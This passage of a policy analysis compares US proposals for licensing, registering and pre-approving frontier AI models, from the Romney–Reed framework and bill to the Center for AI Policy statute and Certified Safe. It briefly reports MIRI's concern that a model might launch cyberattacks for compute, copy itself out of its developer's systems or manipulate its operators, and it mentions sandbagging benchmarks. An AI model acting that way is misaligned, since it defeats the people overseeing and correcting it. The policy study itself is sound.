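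Under a standing licence, the regulator therefore reviews a company's general practices, not individual experiments. This most resembles the pathogen review's criterion on whether a laboratory can work safely, but the HHS panel also weighed each project's benefits against its risks and looked for safer methods. A regulator could do the same by making approval of each large run a condition of the licence, but the developer would then need a permit for each of those runs as well as the licence.

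The six questions have these answers:

1. **What does the reviewer examine?** Under the framework, it is the company's safety programmes and information about its models. In New York, it is mainly the people who run the company and the uses they plan for each system.
2. **When does the review happen?** The framework sets no stage. The New York review comes before a system goes into use, and usually after its development.
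3. **Who decides?** The framework would create an independent oversight body. New York would leave the decision to its Secretary of State, with advice from the council.
4. **By what standard?** A company would have to maintain the framework's four programmes, but no text defines how good they must be. New York's standard is the applicant's character and fitness.
5. **Can the reviewer refuse, or set conditions?** The framework sets conditions and only implies a power to refuse. New York's Secretary could refuse, suspend or revoke a licence, and could order changes to a system after inspecting it.
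6. **What happens if no answer comes?** The framework has no deadline. New York has none for a new licence either, so an applicant would have to wait. For a modification or upgrade, silence counts as approval after 30 business days, or 60 if the Secretary extends the period. An understaffed department would therefore delay new systems while letting changes to existing ones through unexamined.

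## The Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework of 2024 and its bill

In 2024 four other senators proposed licensing the finished model instead of the company. Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King set out the framework in a letter of 16 April 2024 to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group. Romney had told a hearing the previous September that he was "more terrified about AI" than hopeful, as Beal-Cvetko (2024) reported in *Mitt Romney, senators release proposal to limit potential risk of artificial intelligence*. In December the four, joined by Democrat Maggie Hassan, introduced a bill based on the framework, but with a power to ban in place of the licence. The bill expired with that Congress about two weeks later.

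### Four dangers and one threshold

The framework deals only with AI that could help someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. The senators acknowledged that AI could also spread disinformation, enable fraud, entrench bias, invade privacy, disrupt elections and threaten jobs, but left those harms to other proposals, which they wanted Congress to consider alongside theirs. They focused on these weapons because terrorists or hostile states could use them to cause widespread harm, and the government might lack the legal powers to respond. They conceded that a determined person could already find much of the information online, but worried that a single tool could gather it together for non-experts.

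This narrow scope gives a reviewer a fairly clear question to answer, but it leaves out dangerous actions a model might take by itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) raised this in its comments to Romney's office. A model might launch a cyberattack to get more computing power, copy itself out of the developer's systems or manipulate its operators, even if its users meant well. Since this could happen during training or internal use, MIRI wanted developers to test for it from training onwards. It admitted that such tests would be harder than tests for misuse, and that nobody yet knew how to bring out everything a model can do.

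The framework would apply to a model that meets two conditions:

- Its training takes more than 10^26 operations.
- It is either a broadly capable, general-purpose model or one intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development.

The senators took the threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order (Federal Register, 2023) but left out the order's lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. A specialised biology model would therefore need a thousand times more computation to come under their framework than under the order. They may have wanted to spare university laboratories, but the omission is odd in a plan to prevent biological weapons.

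The Office of Senator Jack Reed said in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* that the framework applied only to models "still yet to be developed". xAI released the first model above the threshold, Grok-3, in February 2025, according to the data behind *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It concluded that regulators would have to either handle many models or raise the threshold.

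MIRI instead expected that the threshold would need to be lowered, because the computation needed for a given capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations in April 2024 would take only about 6 × 10^24 in December 2026. Both arguments hold, because a fixed threshold covers more and more models while models too small to reach it gain the capabilities that worried the senators in 2024. Raising the threshold would reduce the regulator's workload but exempt more models that have those capabilities.

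### Chips, training and release

The framework would impose duties at three points, but only the last requires permission.

The first is hardware. Companies that sell or rent out large amounts of computing hardware for AI would have to notify an oversight body of large purchases or heavy use, and meet a standard for vetting customers, especially foreign ones. The senators suggested using the executive order's cut-off for large computing clusters, a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size could reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days at full theoretical speed, though real training runs are slower. Because the reports would come from suppliers, the government could spot a customer who had enough chips for a frontier training run but had not disclosed one.

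Under the second point, on development, a developer would notify the oversight body when developing a frontier model and before starting a training run, but would not have to wait for an answer. It would also have to build in safeguards against the four dangers and meet cybersecurity standards to prevent theft or leaks of the model. The senators were less definite about checking compliance, writing only that developers "could be required" to report what they had done.

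The third point covers deployment. Before releasing the model, the developer would need to have it evaluated and obtain a licence. The evaluation would consider only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four dangers. The framework does not specify who would carry it out, and MIRI urged the senators to require outside audits so that companies would not evaluate their own models.

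The licence would have tiers limiting how widely the developer could share the model. A low-risk model could be licensed for open-source release, while a riskier one might be licensed only for vetted customers or limited public use. For example, a model that was good at finding software flaws might be available to security firms but not to the general public. The framework has no tier for a model too dangerous for any customer, though the oversight body could presumably refuse to license it.

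The lowest tier could allow the open release of models that are easily made dangerous. A model may be low-risk because it knows little about weapons, or because its developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests. An evaluation of safeguards could approve both, but anyone who downloads the second model can remove its safety training. MIRI points out that this takes only quick, cheap fine-tuning, and recommends treating any model whose weights will be public as if it had no safety training. A developer could then get an open-source licence only for a model that was safe without its refusals.

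### Who would oversee it

The senators offered four options for the oversight body and gave a reason for each:

- **A new interagency body** could draw on experts from several agencies and coordinate their work. The model is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for risks to national security.
- **The Department of Commerce** could use two of its existing agencies, the standards institute NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls.
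- **The Department of Energy** knows high-performance computing, oversees the National Laboratories and has long experience with classified information.
- **A new agency** could take on risks that do not fit neatly into any existing agency's remit.

The senators listed hardly any drawbacks, though the case for a new agency implies that the two departments would have to stretch their existing roles. Other possible drawbacks are that a new agency would take time to build, an interagency body could stall when its members disagreed, and Commerce is also responsible for promoting American business. Whichever body Congress chose, the senators wanted it to have both AI scientists and specialists in the four dangers.

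### What changed in the bill

The U.S. Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, combines the first two options. It would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce, headed by a Senate-confirmed Under Secretary. Eight other bodies, including the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency, would each lend it at least one employee for a year or more. The Office could also hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules, which would help it compete with AI companies on pay. The bill authorises $50 million for the Office's work.

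The table compares the two versions.

| Point | Framework, April 2024 | Bill, December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | The same, plus radiological | Slightly wider |
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations, with regular reassessment | 10^26 operations, with proposed changes going to Congress at least every two years | Procedure added |
| Chip sales and cloud computing | Suppliers report large purchases or use and vet customers | Suppliers vet foreign customers | Loosened |
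| Data centres | No separate duty on owners | Owners report who they are and where the largest centres are | Added |
| Start of training | Developer notifies the government | No notice | Dropped |
| Safety during development | Safeguards and security standards, perhaps with reports | Binding standards, with compulsory reports | Tightened |
| Release | Developer needs a licence | Developer sends test results, and the Office may ban the model | Loosened |
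| Limits on distribution | Tiers of licence | None, short of a ban | Dropped |
| Time for review | No limit | 90 days | Added |
| Penalties | None specified | Prison and daily fines | Tightened |

Under the bill, the Office would design a test, and developers would run it themselves before release. The sponsors call this a "take-home test" in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* (Office of Senator Maggie Hassan). The developer would send the Office the results, a written notice and any further material it requested, and the Office would use standard scoring guides to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient. This is close to what MIRI had warned against, because the developer does the testing and the bill does not require anyone else to repeat it. The bill also forbids the Office to require tests for dangers beyond the five in the table,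 so the Office could not make developers test for loss of control, which MIRI had asked it to cover.

The test would measure how much a model adds to what a person could do without a frontier model covered by the bill. This stops a developer from arguing that its model is harmless because a rival's equally powerful model already gives the same help. But that baseline could include smaller models below the threshold. As those improve, the baseline rises, and a dangerous frontier model might pass because it adds little to what the smaller models already offer.

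The largest change was to the rules for release. Under the framework, a developer needed a licence before releasing a model. Under the bill, the Office may review the model after receiving the notice, and may ban it if the review finds insufficient protection against the listed dangers, but it is not required to do either. The sponsors' summary promises a "presumption of approval". No clause of the bill uses that phrase, but the procedure has much the same effect, because a model stays legal unless the Office bans it.

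The bill does not clearly require the developer to wait for the review. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* describes the 90 days as a window that developers must give the Office. However, the bill requires only a test and a notice, and prohibits the release of models that the Office has already banned. A developer could argue that it was free to release a model the day after sending the notice. If it published the weights, a ban three months later would achieve little. The Secretary of Commerce could close this gap by setting timelines through regulation, but the bill does not require it.

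The ban is also less selective than the tiers. It covers any access outside the developer's custody, so it would stop a release to a few vetted hospitals as well as a public release. The Office would have to explain its decision, and the developer could presumably return with a more limited plan, but the bill gives the Office no express power to approve a model for only some customers.

Anyone who knowingly released a banned model could go to prison for up to ten years. Other violations would bring fines of up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General could seek a court order. A developer that released its model without the test would risk $90 million in fines over 90 days, which is little for a company that spends billions on AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a later federal draft has the same maximum daily fine and 10^26 threshold.

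The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) praised the combination of business-friendly procedures and strict penalties on the grounds that it would greatly improve security with little or no harm to innovation. The limited effect on innovation is plausible, since a company could prepare its product while the Office reviewed the model. The gain in security is more doubtful without a clear duty to wait for the review.

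### One model's route to release

Suppose the bill has become law, its rules are in force, and an American developer plans to train a general-purpose model using 3 × 10^26 operations.

1. The developer buys chips from an American supplier. The supplier has to vet only foreign customers, so nobody tells the government about the purchase.
2. It installs the chips in a data centre with a theoretical capacity of 1.5 × 10^20 operations per second. The owner reports the centre's location.
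3. It starts training without notifying anyone. At 40 percent of the theoretical capacity, the run takes 58 days. The developer has to follow the security and safety-testing standards and report on how it does so, but nobody approves the plan.
4. Its staff use the model for 60 days. The bill does not count this as deployment, so no test is due.
5. The developer runs the government's test and finds that the model makes it easier for novices to plan a chemical attack. It adds a filter, repeats the test, and sends the results to the Office with its notice.
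6. The Office accepts the notice and begins a review. The 90 days run from acceptance, and the bill sets no deadline for accepting a notice. The developer decides to wait.
7. On day 90 the Office finds that users can easily get around the filter. It bans the model and tells the developer why by day 95.
8. The developer improves the filter and asks for a second review on day 110. The Office must carry out this one, and has until day 200 to finish and day 205 to report the result. The developer could instead have appealed to the Secretary of Commerce, who would also have had 90 days.
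9. The model passes and the developer sells access to it. If it published the weights instead, users could run the model without the filter, so the Office would need to judge the model without it too.

The Office first sees test results for this model almost four months after training began. If the developer publishes the weights, even a small company that adapted the model and shared its version would apparently have to run the test and notify the Office, because the bill counts anyone who fine-tunes a covered model as a developer.

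### The six questions

1. **What does the reviewer examine?** In both versions it is the finished model. Under the bill the Office would work mainly from the developer's own test results.
2. **When does the review happen?** It happens after training and internal use, and before release to anyone outside the company. Under the bill, part of it could happen after release if the developer did not wait.
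3. **Who decides?** The framework leaves this open. Under the bill it is the Under Secretary, with an appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Neither would be funding the model, unlike the agencies that had the last word on pathogen research.
4. **By what standard?** The safeguards must be sufficient, but neither version defines how much risk is acceptable. Unlike the pathogen panel, the Office would not weigh benefits either.
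5. **Can the reviewer refuse, or set conditions?** The framework's oversight body could do both through its licences. The Office could ban a model and suggest changes, but the bill has no conditional approval.
6. **What happens if no answer comes?** Under the framework, the developer has no licence and cannot release the model. Under the bill, there is no ban and it can.

Neither version required approval for the training itself. Under the framework, the government would have learned that a run was about to start but would have had no power to stop it. The bill dropped the notice requirement but made the security and safety standards binding, so a court might have ordered a developer that ignored them to fix its security before continuing. A developer that met the standards could have trained any model.

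## Designs for registration and tiered licences

Under the Romney framework, duties applied only to models above a single threshold. A tiered scheme has several thresholds. It places each model or developer in a tier using a measure such as training computation or a test score, and the duties increase with each tier. Typically the lowest tier has no duties, a middle tier requires registration and the highest requires a licence. The Romney licence also had tiers, but they limited only who could use a finished model.

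US rules for medical devices already combine registration with requirements that depend on risk, as Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) explain in the law review article *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. Every manufacturer registers with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and lists its devices before selling them. Low-risk devices then face only general controls, while riskier ones may need a manufacturing inspection and approval before sale. A regulator can therefore spend most of its time on the few products that could do serious harm.

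The rules a developer faces depend heavily on what defines the tiers. California's SB 53, a transparency law passed in 2025, has two tiers and no licence. According to the California Assembly, developers that reach its compute threshold must publish a basic transparency report, and those that also have over $500 million in annual revenue must write and follow a full safety framework. Other schemes base tiers on signs of danger. Future of Life Institute's *Governance Framework Figure* (2023) requires registration for models that show early signs of dangerous capabilities, such as unreliable instructions for making bioweapons, and puts a 10^26 FLOP threshold one level higher. Any threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it, and Brookings reports this worry about the California law. With more tiers, each threshold adds fewer requirements, but there are more thresholds to stay below.

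### What each tool can do

Guha and colleagues examine four tools that a tiered scheme might combine: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. For each, they ask whether developers would have the technical means to comply, whether an agency could run it, and whether it would conflict with other goals.

Disclosing information about a model to the public is most useful when people can act on it, but it can also backfire. In several studies, advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest then gave more biased advice, and their clients found it harder to turn the advice down. Requiring developers to explain how a model reaches its answers might push them towards models that are easier to explain but less accurate.

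Registration gives the government information and gives each model an official identity, so regulators can tell whether two incident reports concern the same system. But someone has to check what developers submit. Sponsors of US clinical trials must report their results to a federal database, and in one sample almost 55 percent of trials had broken the rules. Late reporting can bring penalties of thousands of dollars a day, but officials had avoided imposing them. A broad AI register could also overwhelm its staff, since the model-sharing site Hugging Face alone hosted over 120,000 models when Guha and colleagues wrote.

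Licensing can keep a product off the market until it meets a standard, but it is hard to write a standard for a general-purpose model. Crash tests, by comparison, work because engineers know how cars crash. Updates are also hard to regulate. The FDA had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024 and has begun to approve some planned updates in advance, though Guha and colleagues think the agency's methods may not suit frontier models. The FDA also cut its median review time for drugs from 2.8 years in 1986–1992 to 10.1 months for standard applications in 2018, but researchers suspect it did this partly by accepting weaker evidence.

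Auditing checks whether a system performs as its developer claims and complies with the rules. People trust financial audits largely because accountants apply uniform standards, which AI auditors mostly lack. Audits are also expensive, and auditors need to be independent of the companies they examine.

These tools overlap in practice. A disclosure rule can cost so much to follow that it works like a licence, or even a ban. All four can target the wrong thing. Guha and colleagues found that Wikipedia gave much the same pointers on starting a pandemic as ChatGPT, and suggested that controls on laboratories and their suppliers might do more good. Their comparison used a chatbot from 2023, so it is weak evidence about current models. Controls on materials would still help, whichever source a terrorist used.

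### A national registry

The best-known proposal for registration is *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, published by Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly in July 2023. They argued that governments knew only what companies chose to tell them, and could not sensibly decide on stricter rules until they knew who was building what. Cuéllar later co-wrote, with Guha, the article that lists the problems with registers.

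The registry would work as follows:

1. The government sets a threshold based on size and capabilities, near GPT-4 or slightly above it.
2. The developer of a model above the threshold confidentially describes its size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. It does not hand over the model or the data.
3. A secure office, perhaps in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security, keeps the register.
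4. Nobody may deploy or use an unregistered model above the threshold. Customers can therefore ask a developer for proof of registration.

This registration scheme is not pre-approval, because no official has to judge whether the model is safe. But the penalties for an inadequate or deceptive filing include removal from the register, after which no one could legally use the model. A government that interpreted "inadequate" broadly would therefore have something like a power to withdraw a licence. Hadfield and colleagues did not propose using removal this way, though they called registration a foundation for licensing where a need arose.

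They also expected registration to separate honest developers from those with something to hide. That works only if the government can find developers that fail to register, for example through chip sales. *AI Model Registries* (2024), a fuller version that Hadfield wrote with three others, would require developers to report a model before deploying it publicly, according to a summary by McKernon, Glasser and colleagues. A model that a company used only internally might therefore never be registered.

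### The reporting duty of 2023

The United States came closest to such a register under President Biden's executive order of October 2023. A company that was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to, had to tell the Commerce Department about:

- the training and the measures protecting it from theft or sabotage
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them
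- the results of tests in which people deliberately tried to make the model do harm

Developers of specialised biology models had to report the same information, but from a lower threshold. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

The Commerce Department drafted a rule to collect the reports every quarter. In its October 2024 response, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), the Future of Life Institute asked for the reports to give a fuller picture of safety tests. It also wanted a registry of chips and a confidential way for employees to report concerns. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025 (LawAI, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*).

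The reporting duty was barely tested before it ended. Schuett and colleagues observed in 2024 that it applied to systems more advanced than any that then existed. The first such system, Grok-3, came out a month after the order ended. Companies may have reported plans, but they had hardly any finished models to report.

### ControlAI's three licences

Two advocacy groups have published complete designs that go further. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a policy brief from a group that campaigns against superintelligence, proposes turning the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) into an independent regulator. It describes a "three-tiered licensing system":

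- **Training licence:** A developer needs one to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. It submits a detailed plan for managing the risks, including how to shut the system down.
- **Compute licence:** Cloud providers and data centres need one if they operate above 10^17 FLOP per second. They must track their hardware and know their customers.
- **Application licence:** A developer needs one to build an application on a licensed model, and must declare its purposes and the sectors that will use it. Approval is automatic if the application is substantially similar to a licensed one and no significant capability has improved.

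These licences cover three activities rather than three levels of danger, and a company could need all of them. The training threshold is fairly low. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (March 2024) treated 10^25 FLOP as roughly a $10 million training run and thought many companies had already spent that much. The compute threshold is lower still. About a hundred Nvidia H100 chips would exceed it, and at the threshold speed they would take more than three years to reach 10^25 FLOP. A low threshold might stop a developer from splitting a run among small data centres, but it would also cover many facilities that could never carry out a frontier run alone.

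Four bans would apply to every model, however small. Developers could not build AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, lacks a robust safety case for its dangerous capabilities, escapes its designated environment, or improves or develops other AI. The last ban would affect the leading developers immediately, since they already use models to help design new ones.

A commission would run the regulator. The President would nominate its members and the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority. A separate AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order the shutdown of a dangerous model. The brief includes no deadline for decisions and no appeal, although a company could presumably challenge a refusal in court.

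### The Center for AI Policy's model statute

The Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) presented a much more detailed design, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. This was a draft by advocates for Congress to adapt, and it had no congressional sponsors when it came out in April 2024, according to a post about the *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *RTFB*, went through the text section by section. It would create a new federal agency and four tiers:

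- **Low concern:** The final training run took less than 10^24 FLOP. The developer has no duties.
- **Medium concern:** The run took at least 10^24 FLOP, and the model does not belong in a higher tier. Before training, the developer registers who is doing the work, where, for what purpose and with how much computation, along with the model's scores on benchmarks (standard tests) that the agency selects. It then tests the model every month, and must stop training if the model scores 80 percent on any of the benchmarks listed in the statute.
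- **High concern:** The model has a capability that could pose a major security risk, or is at or very near the frontier. The developer needs permits.
- **Extremely high concern:** The agency has 12 months to define this tier and 30 months to set conditions for deployment. It would consider, for example, whether the developer can prove mathematically that the model is safe. Mowshowitz thinks no such model could currently pass, which would make this a ban.

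A high-concern model would need separate permits for the hardware, the training, the possession of its weights, and its deployment. Each permit would cover only what the application describes, so substantial changes would require a new one. For narrow tools, such as weather forecasting or fraud detection, the application would be under two pages long.

Three randomly selected officials, called "AI judges", would score each application within 60 days. For training applications, they would consider the intended capabilities, the developer's theory of how these will emerge, and its plan for stopping if the results differ from the forecast. They could approve the application, refuse it, ask for revisions or set conditions such as insurance or an outside audit. A developer could appeal to a permanent board, which could reconsider the case from the beginning, and then to the courts.

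Mowshowitz supported most of the statute's aims but objected to the scoring. A company could spend heavily on a model without knowing what score it needed, and because the judges would also score its reputation, they could favour developers they liked. He also thought the appeals process guarded against the wrong mistake. Criminal courts let defendants appeal because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, but in licensing, approving a dangerous model is worse than refusing a safe one. That seems right for the most dangerous models, but a developer wrongly refused a permit for an ordinary one would need some remedy.

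The penalties also create an incentive not to apply, because someone who trains a model after a refusal could go to prison for 10 to 25 years, while someone who trains one without applying risks only six months to a year. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) is a later version that bases permits on audits by independent private firms.

### Three models under the 2024 statute

Suppose the 2024 statute is in force and three developers each plan a new general-purpose model.

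Model A takes 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which puts it in the lowest tier, so its developer doesn't have to notify anyone and can publish the weights. Most of the large open-weight models in a dataset from Epoch AI took between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, so they would be in this tier too.

Training Model B takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP over 90 days. Its developer registers the plan and starts. On day 30 the model's best benchmark score is 58 percent, but on day 60 it reaches 81 percent, so the developer stops training. The developer applies for hardware, weights and training permits together and gets them on day 120. It finishes training on day 150, applies for a deployment permit and releases the model on day 210.

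Model C takes 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, which is Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in 2025. Model C's developer knows it will be near the frontier and applies for the first three permits at once. Training runs from day 60 to day 150, and the developer releases the model on day 210.

Models B and C both reach the public 120 days later than they would without the statute, assuming the judges take the full 60 days each time. But the delay could cost B's developer proportionally more, because its chips sit idle in the middle of a run, while C's developer can schedule its chips around the first decision. A developer that expected a medium-concern model to cross the threshold might therefore prefer to apply for permits at the start.

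The other rules would treat the same models quite differently.

| Model | 2024 statute | ControlAI | 2023 executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 5 × 10^23 FLOP | No duties | Four bans, no training licence | No report |
| B: 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Registration, then permits | Four bans, no training licence | No report |
| C: 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | Permits | Four bans and a training licence | Report |

ControlAI's compute licence might still cover the data centre that trained model A. Finishing that run in 60 days at 40 percent of theoretical speed would require a capacity of about 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP per second.

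### When models change tier

The amount of computation used to train a model is a poor guide to its capabilities, and becomes a worse one as methods improve. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, took 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, slightly less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight months earlier. But the newer model was much better at programming. The true figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet could be anywhere from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26, a range that covers almost all of the gap between ControlAI's threshold and the executive order's. A regulator would need the developer's records to tell reliably which thresholds such a model exceeds.

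The computation needed to train a model of a given capability also keeps falling, and Finn (2026) argues that this makes FLOP thresholds less relevant. If it halves every eight months, the rate that MIRI gave Romney's office, training a model as capable as model C would take less than 10^26 FLOP in about five months, less than 10^25 in 31 months, and less than 10^24 in just under five years. The 2024 statute's initial rule would then class such a model as low concern, even though the same capabilities had once required four permits.

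Post-training can have the same effect much sooner, as it did with OpenAI's o1-mini. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* lists the uncertain gains from post-training as one of the main limitations of FLOP thresholds.

State legislators have tried to close parts of this gap. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), California's law counts the computation used for fine-tuning and other changes toward a model's total. The chart's version of New York's RAISE Act, from before the governor signed it, also covered some smaller models made by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. Neither method would cover an independent developer that had found a way to train with less computation.

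Benchmarks avoid that problem but come to cover too many models. Guha and colleagues cite an SAT score of at least 1300 as a criterion in the 2024 statute. The SAT is a US college admissions test, and a year before the statute appeared, OpenAI had reported scores for GPT-4 that added up to 1410. As small, cheap models pass such tests, more of them enter the high tier, and the agency has to review models that are no longer unusual. Developers could also train a model to fail a benchmark while keeping its other abilities. The statute made deliberate sabotage of a score a crime, but only a misdemeanour.

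Both designs let officials change the thresholds, and the 2024 statute requires a review every September. LawAI's *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* calls updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. But officials would face a difficult choice between letting some capabilities go uncovered and extending registration to more models. At MIRI's rate, the 10^24 threshold would have to fall to about 3.5 × 10^23 after one year to cover the same capabilities. Registration would then apply to Model A and many of the open-weight models in Epoch AI's dataset.

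Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of this by basing companies' duties on their spending. LawAI prefers compute thresholds for now, combined with other measures, because they are clear and measurable.

### The six questions

Of these designs, the Center for AI Policy's statute comes closest to experiment-level review, because each training permit covers one planned system and the judges can refuse it. But HHS required a pathogen project to meet all eight of its criteria, whereas a scoring system could let a good insurance plan make up for a weak plan to stop the training.

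| Question | National registry | ControlAI | 2024 statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the reviewer examine? | The developer's description of its model | Risk plans, data centres and declared uses | Hardware, training plans, security of weights and plans for deployment |
| When does the review happen? | Registration comes before deployment, with no safety review | Before training, and again for applications | Before each step that needs a permit |
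| Who decides? | Nobody grants permission; a government office keeps the register | The regulator, led by a commission | Three judges, with appeals to a board and the courts |
| By what standard? | An adequate and honest description | Safety standards that the regulator would write, plus four bans | Scores on criteria that the agency would set |
| Can the reviewer refuse, or set conditions? | It can remove a model after an inadequate or deceptive filing | It can do both, and the board can shut a model down | Yes, both |
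| What happens if no answer comes? | The developer needs only to be on the register | There is no deadline, so the developer waits | The judges have 60 days, but the developer still needs the permit |

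## Approval of a planned training run before it begins

The Center for AI Policy's training permit is one of a few proposals under which an official would decide whether a single planned training run could start. These proposals most resemble the review of a single pathogen experiment. Belfield's paper ends with such a decision, which is also the first step in a 2024 design modelled on aircraft certification. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would require developers to submit plans before development, but it would also ban some systems outright.

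### From notification to permission

Belfield proposes moving in stages from notification to a compulsory risk assessment, such as a safety case, and finally to approval of each run. The assessment would describe the capabilities and risks the company expects, its information security and its testing plans. Independent assessors could comment on it, or private auditors could do the whole assessment.

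Regulators should approve a run only if they are assured that the risk assessment was thorough and the risks are low. This shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who has to persuade the regulator. If the government merely received a risk assessment, it would have to find a reason to intervene.

Belfield does not define how low the risk must be. One of his comparisons is to rocket launches, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses in the United States. The FAA generally allows no more than one expected casualty among the public per 10,000 launches. Engineers can estimate that risk from failure rates and the likely path of debris. Nobody has comparable statistics for training runs, so an AI regulator would have to rely much more on judgement.

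Security might be easier to judge. Belfield cites a RAND scale with five levels of protection against theft. In September 2024 no company met the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A regulator could therefore refuse a run because the developer could not protect the finished model from theft, even if the plan raised no other concerns.

The regulator would also have to find undeclared runs. Belfield suggests that auditors receive anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres. The auditors might also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to reply in time may be busy with an undeclared run, but the auditor learns nothing else about its work. Regulators could halt such a run and penalise the company and the data centre.

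These proposals assume that frontier training needs a huge concentration of chips. Belfield estimates that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which he thought possible by 2030, would need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power. A run that size would be very hard to hide. But he concedes that his proposals would make much less sense if algorithms improved greatly or developers learned to spread training over many sites. More efficient algorithms would let developers produce dangerous models with smaller runs, though the largest runs would still be just as hard to hide.

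### *Certified Safe*, gate by gate

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes a fuller procedure based mainly on type certification, the FAA's approval of an aircraft design before airlines can use it. The procedure would apply to models that developers plan to train with more than some large amount of computation.

| Stage | Evidence from the developer | Regulator's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Details of the model, a timetable, estimates of how its capabilities will progress, and proof of the agreed safety and security measures | Whether to grant a Training Authorization |
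| During training | A certification plan, with experiments to show that the model meets each requirement | What the model must satisfy before release, known as the Certification Basis |
| After training | Results of the experiments | Whether the results are sound and meet every requirement |
| Release | A model that has passed | The conditions of use, on a "model deployment card", and instructions for keeping the model safe |

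The Training Authorization is the only stage that approves a training run before it begins. The later stages in effect approve the finished model, though they start during training. For example, the regulator might require that a model not substantially help novices make nerve gas. The developer might then propose a trial comparing novices who use the model with novices who have only a search engine.

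Drafting the requirements during training lets the regulator respond to the capabilities the model develops, but the developer has to start spending before it knows what those requirements are. Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about the unknown passing score in the Center for AI Policy's statute. Under this proposal, the developer would at least help write the plan, though that would give it some influence over the requirements its own model must meet.

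The FAA's certification of the Boeing 737 MAX is a cautionary example. The agency let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. Two 737 MAX crashes abroad, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. *Certified Safe* calls the FAA's process remarkably successful, citing only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010 despite more than ten million flights a year, but that figure leaves out both crashes.

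*Certified Safe* lists five problems with its own design:

- A developer might deploy a model without approval, for example internally.
- Nobody has a specific and complete list of what makes a model ready for release.
- Researchers lack reliable experiments to show that a model meets each requirement.
- A compute threshold may also catch models that are safe.
- The procedure could slow American innovation.

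The second and third problems are the most serious, because without a list and reliable experiments there is little to check at the later gates. *Certified Safe* therefore urges agencies and researchers to start work on both well before any law takes effect, and to get better at detecting large training runs. It also recommends stronger whistleblower protection to counter secret internal use.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

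The United States introduced approval for drugs after a mass poisoning. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid antibiotic after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The drug contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. A 1938 law made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but gave the FDA only 60 days to object. In 1962 Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and required trials to test whether drugs worked.

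Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, examined with Carson Ezell whether this approach would suit frontier models. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), they define approval regulation as a combination of minimum experiments and a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They find four areas where AI fits poorly:

- **The product is hard to define.** A pill has a fixed formula, whereas developers keep changing a model and customers connect it to new tools.
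- **The harms are deeply uncertain.** A drug trial can measure how often a side effect occurs. No trial can measure the frequency of a disaster that has never happened.
- **The risks can spread.** Most drugs harm mainly the people who take them, but a model can harm people who have never used it.
- **Many people share the work.** One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell it.

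Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work. They think better tests, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, could solve some of these problems.

*Certified Safe* is more optimistic, partly because few companies can afford to build dangerous models and most develop them in much the same way. These points help a government decide where to require approval, but they don't help a reviewer decide which training runs to approve.

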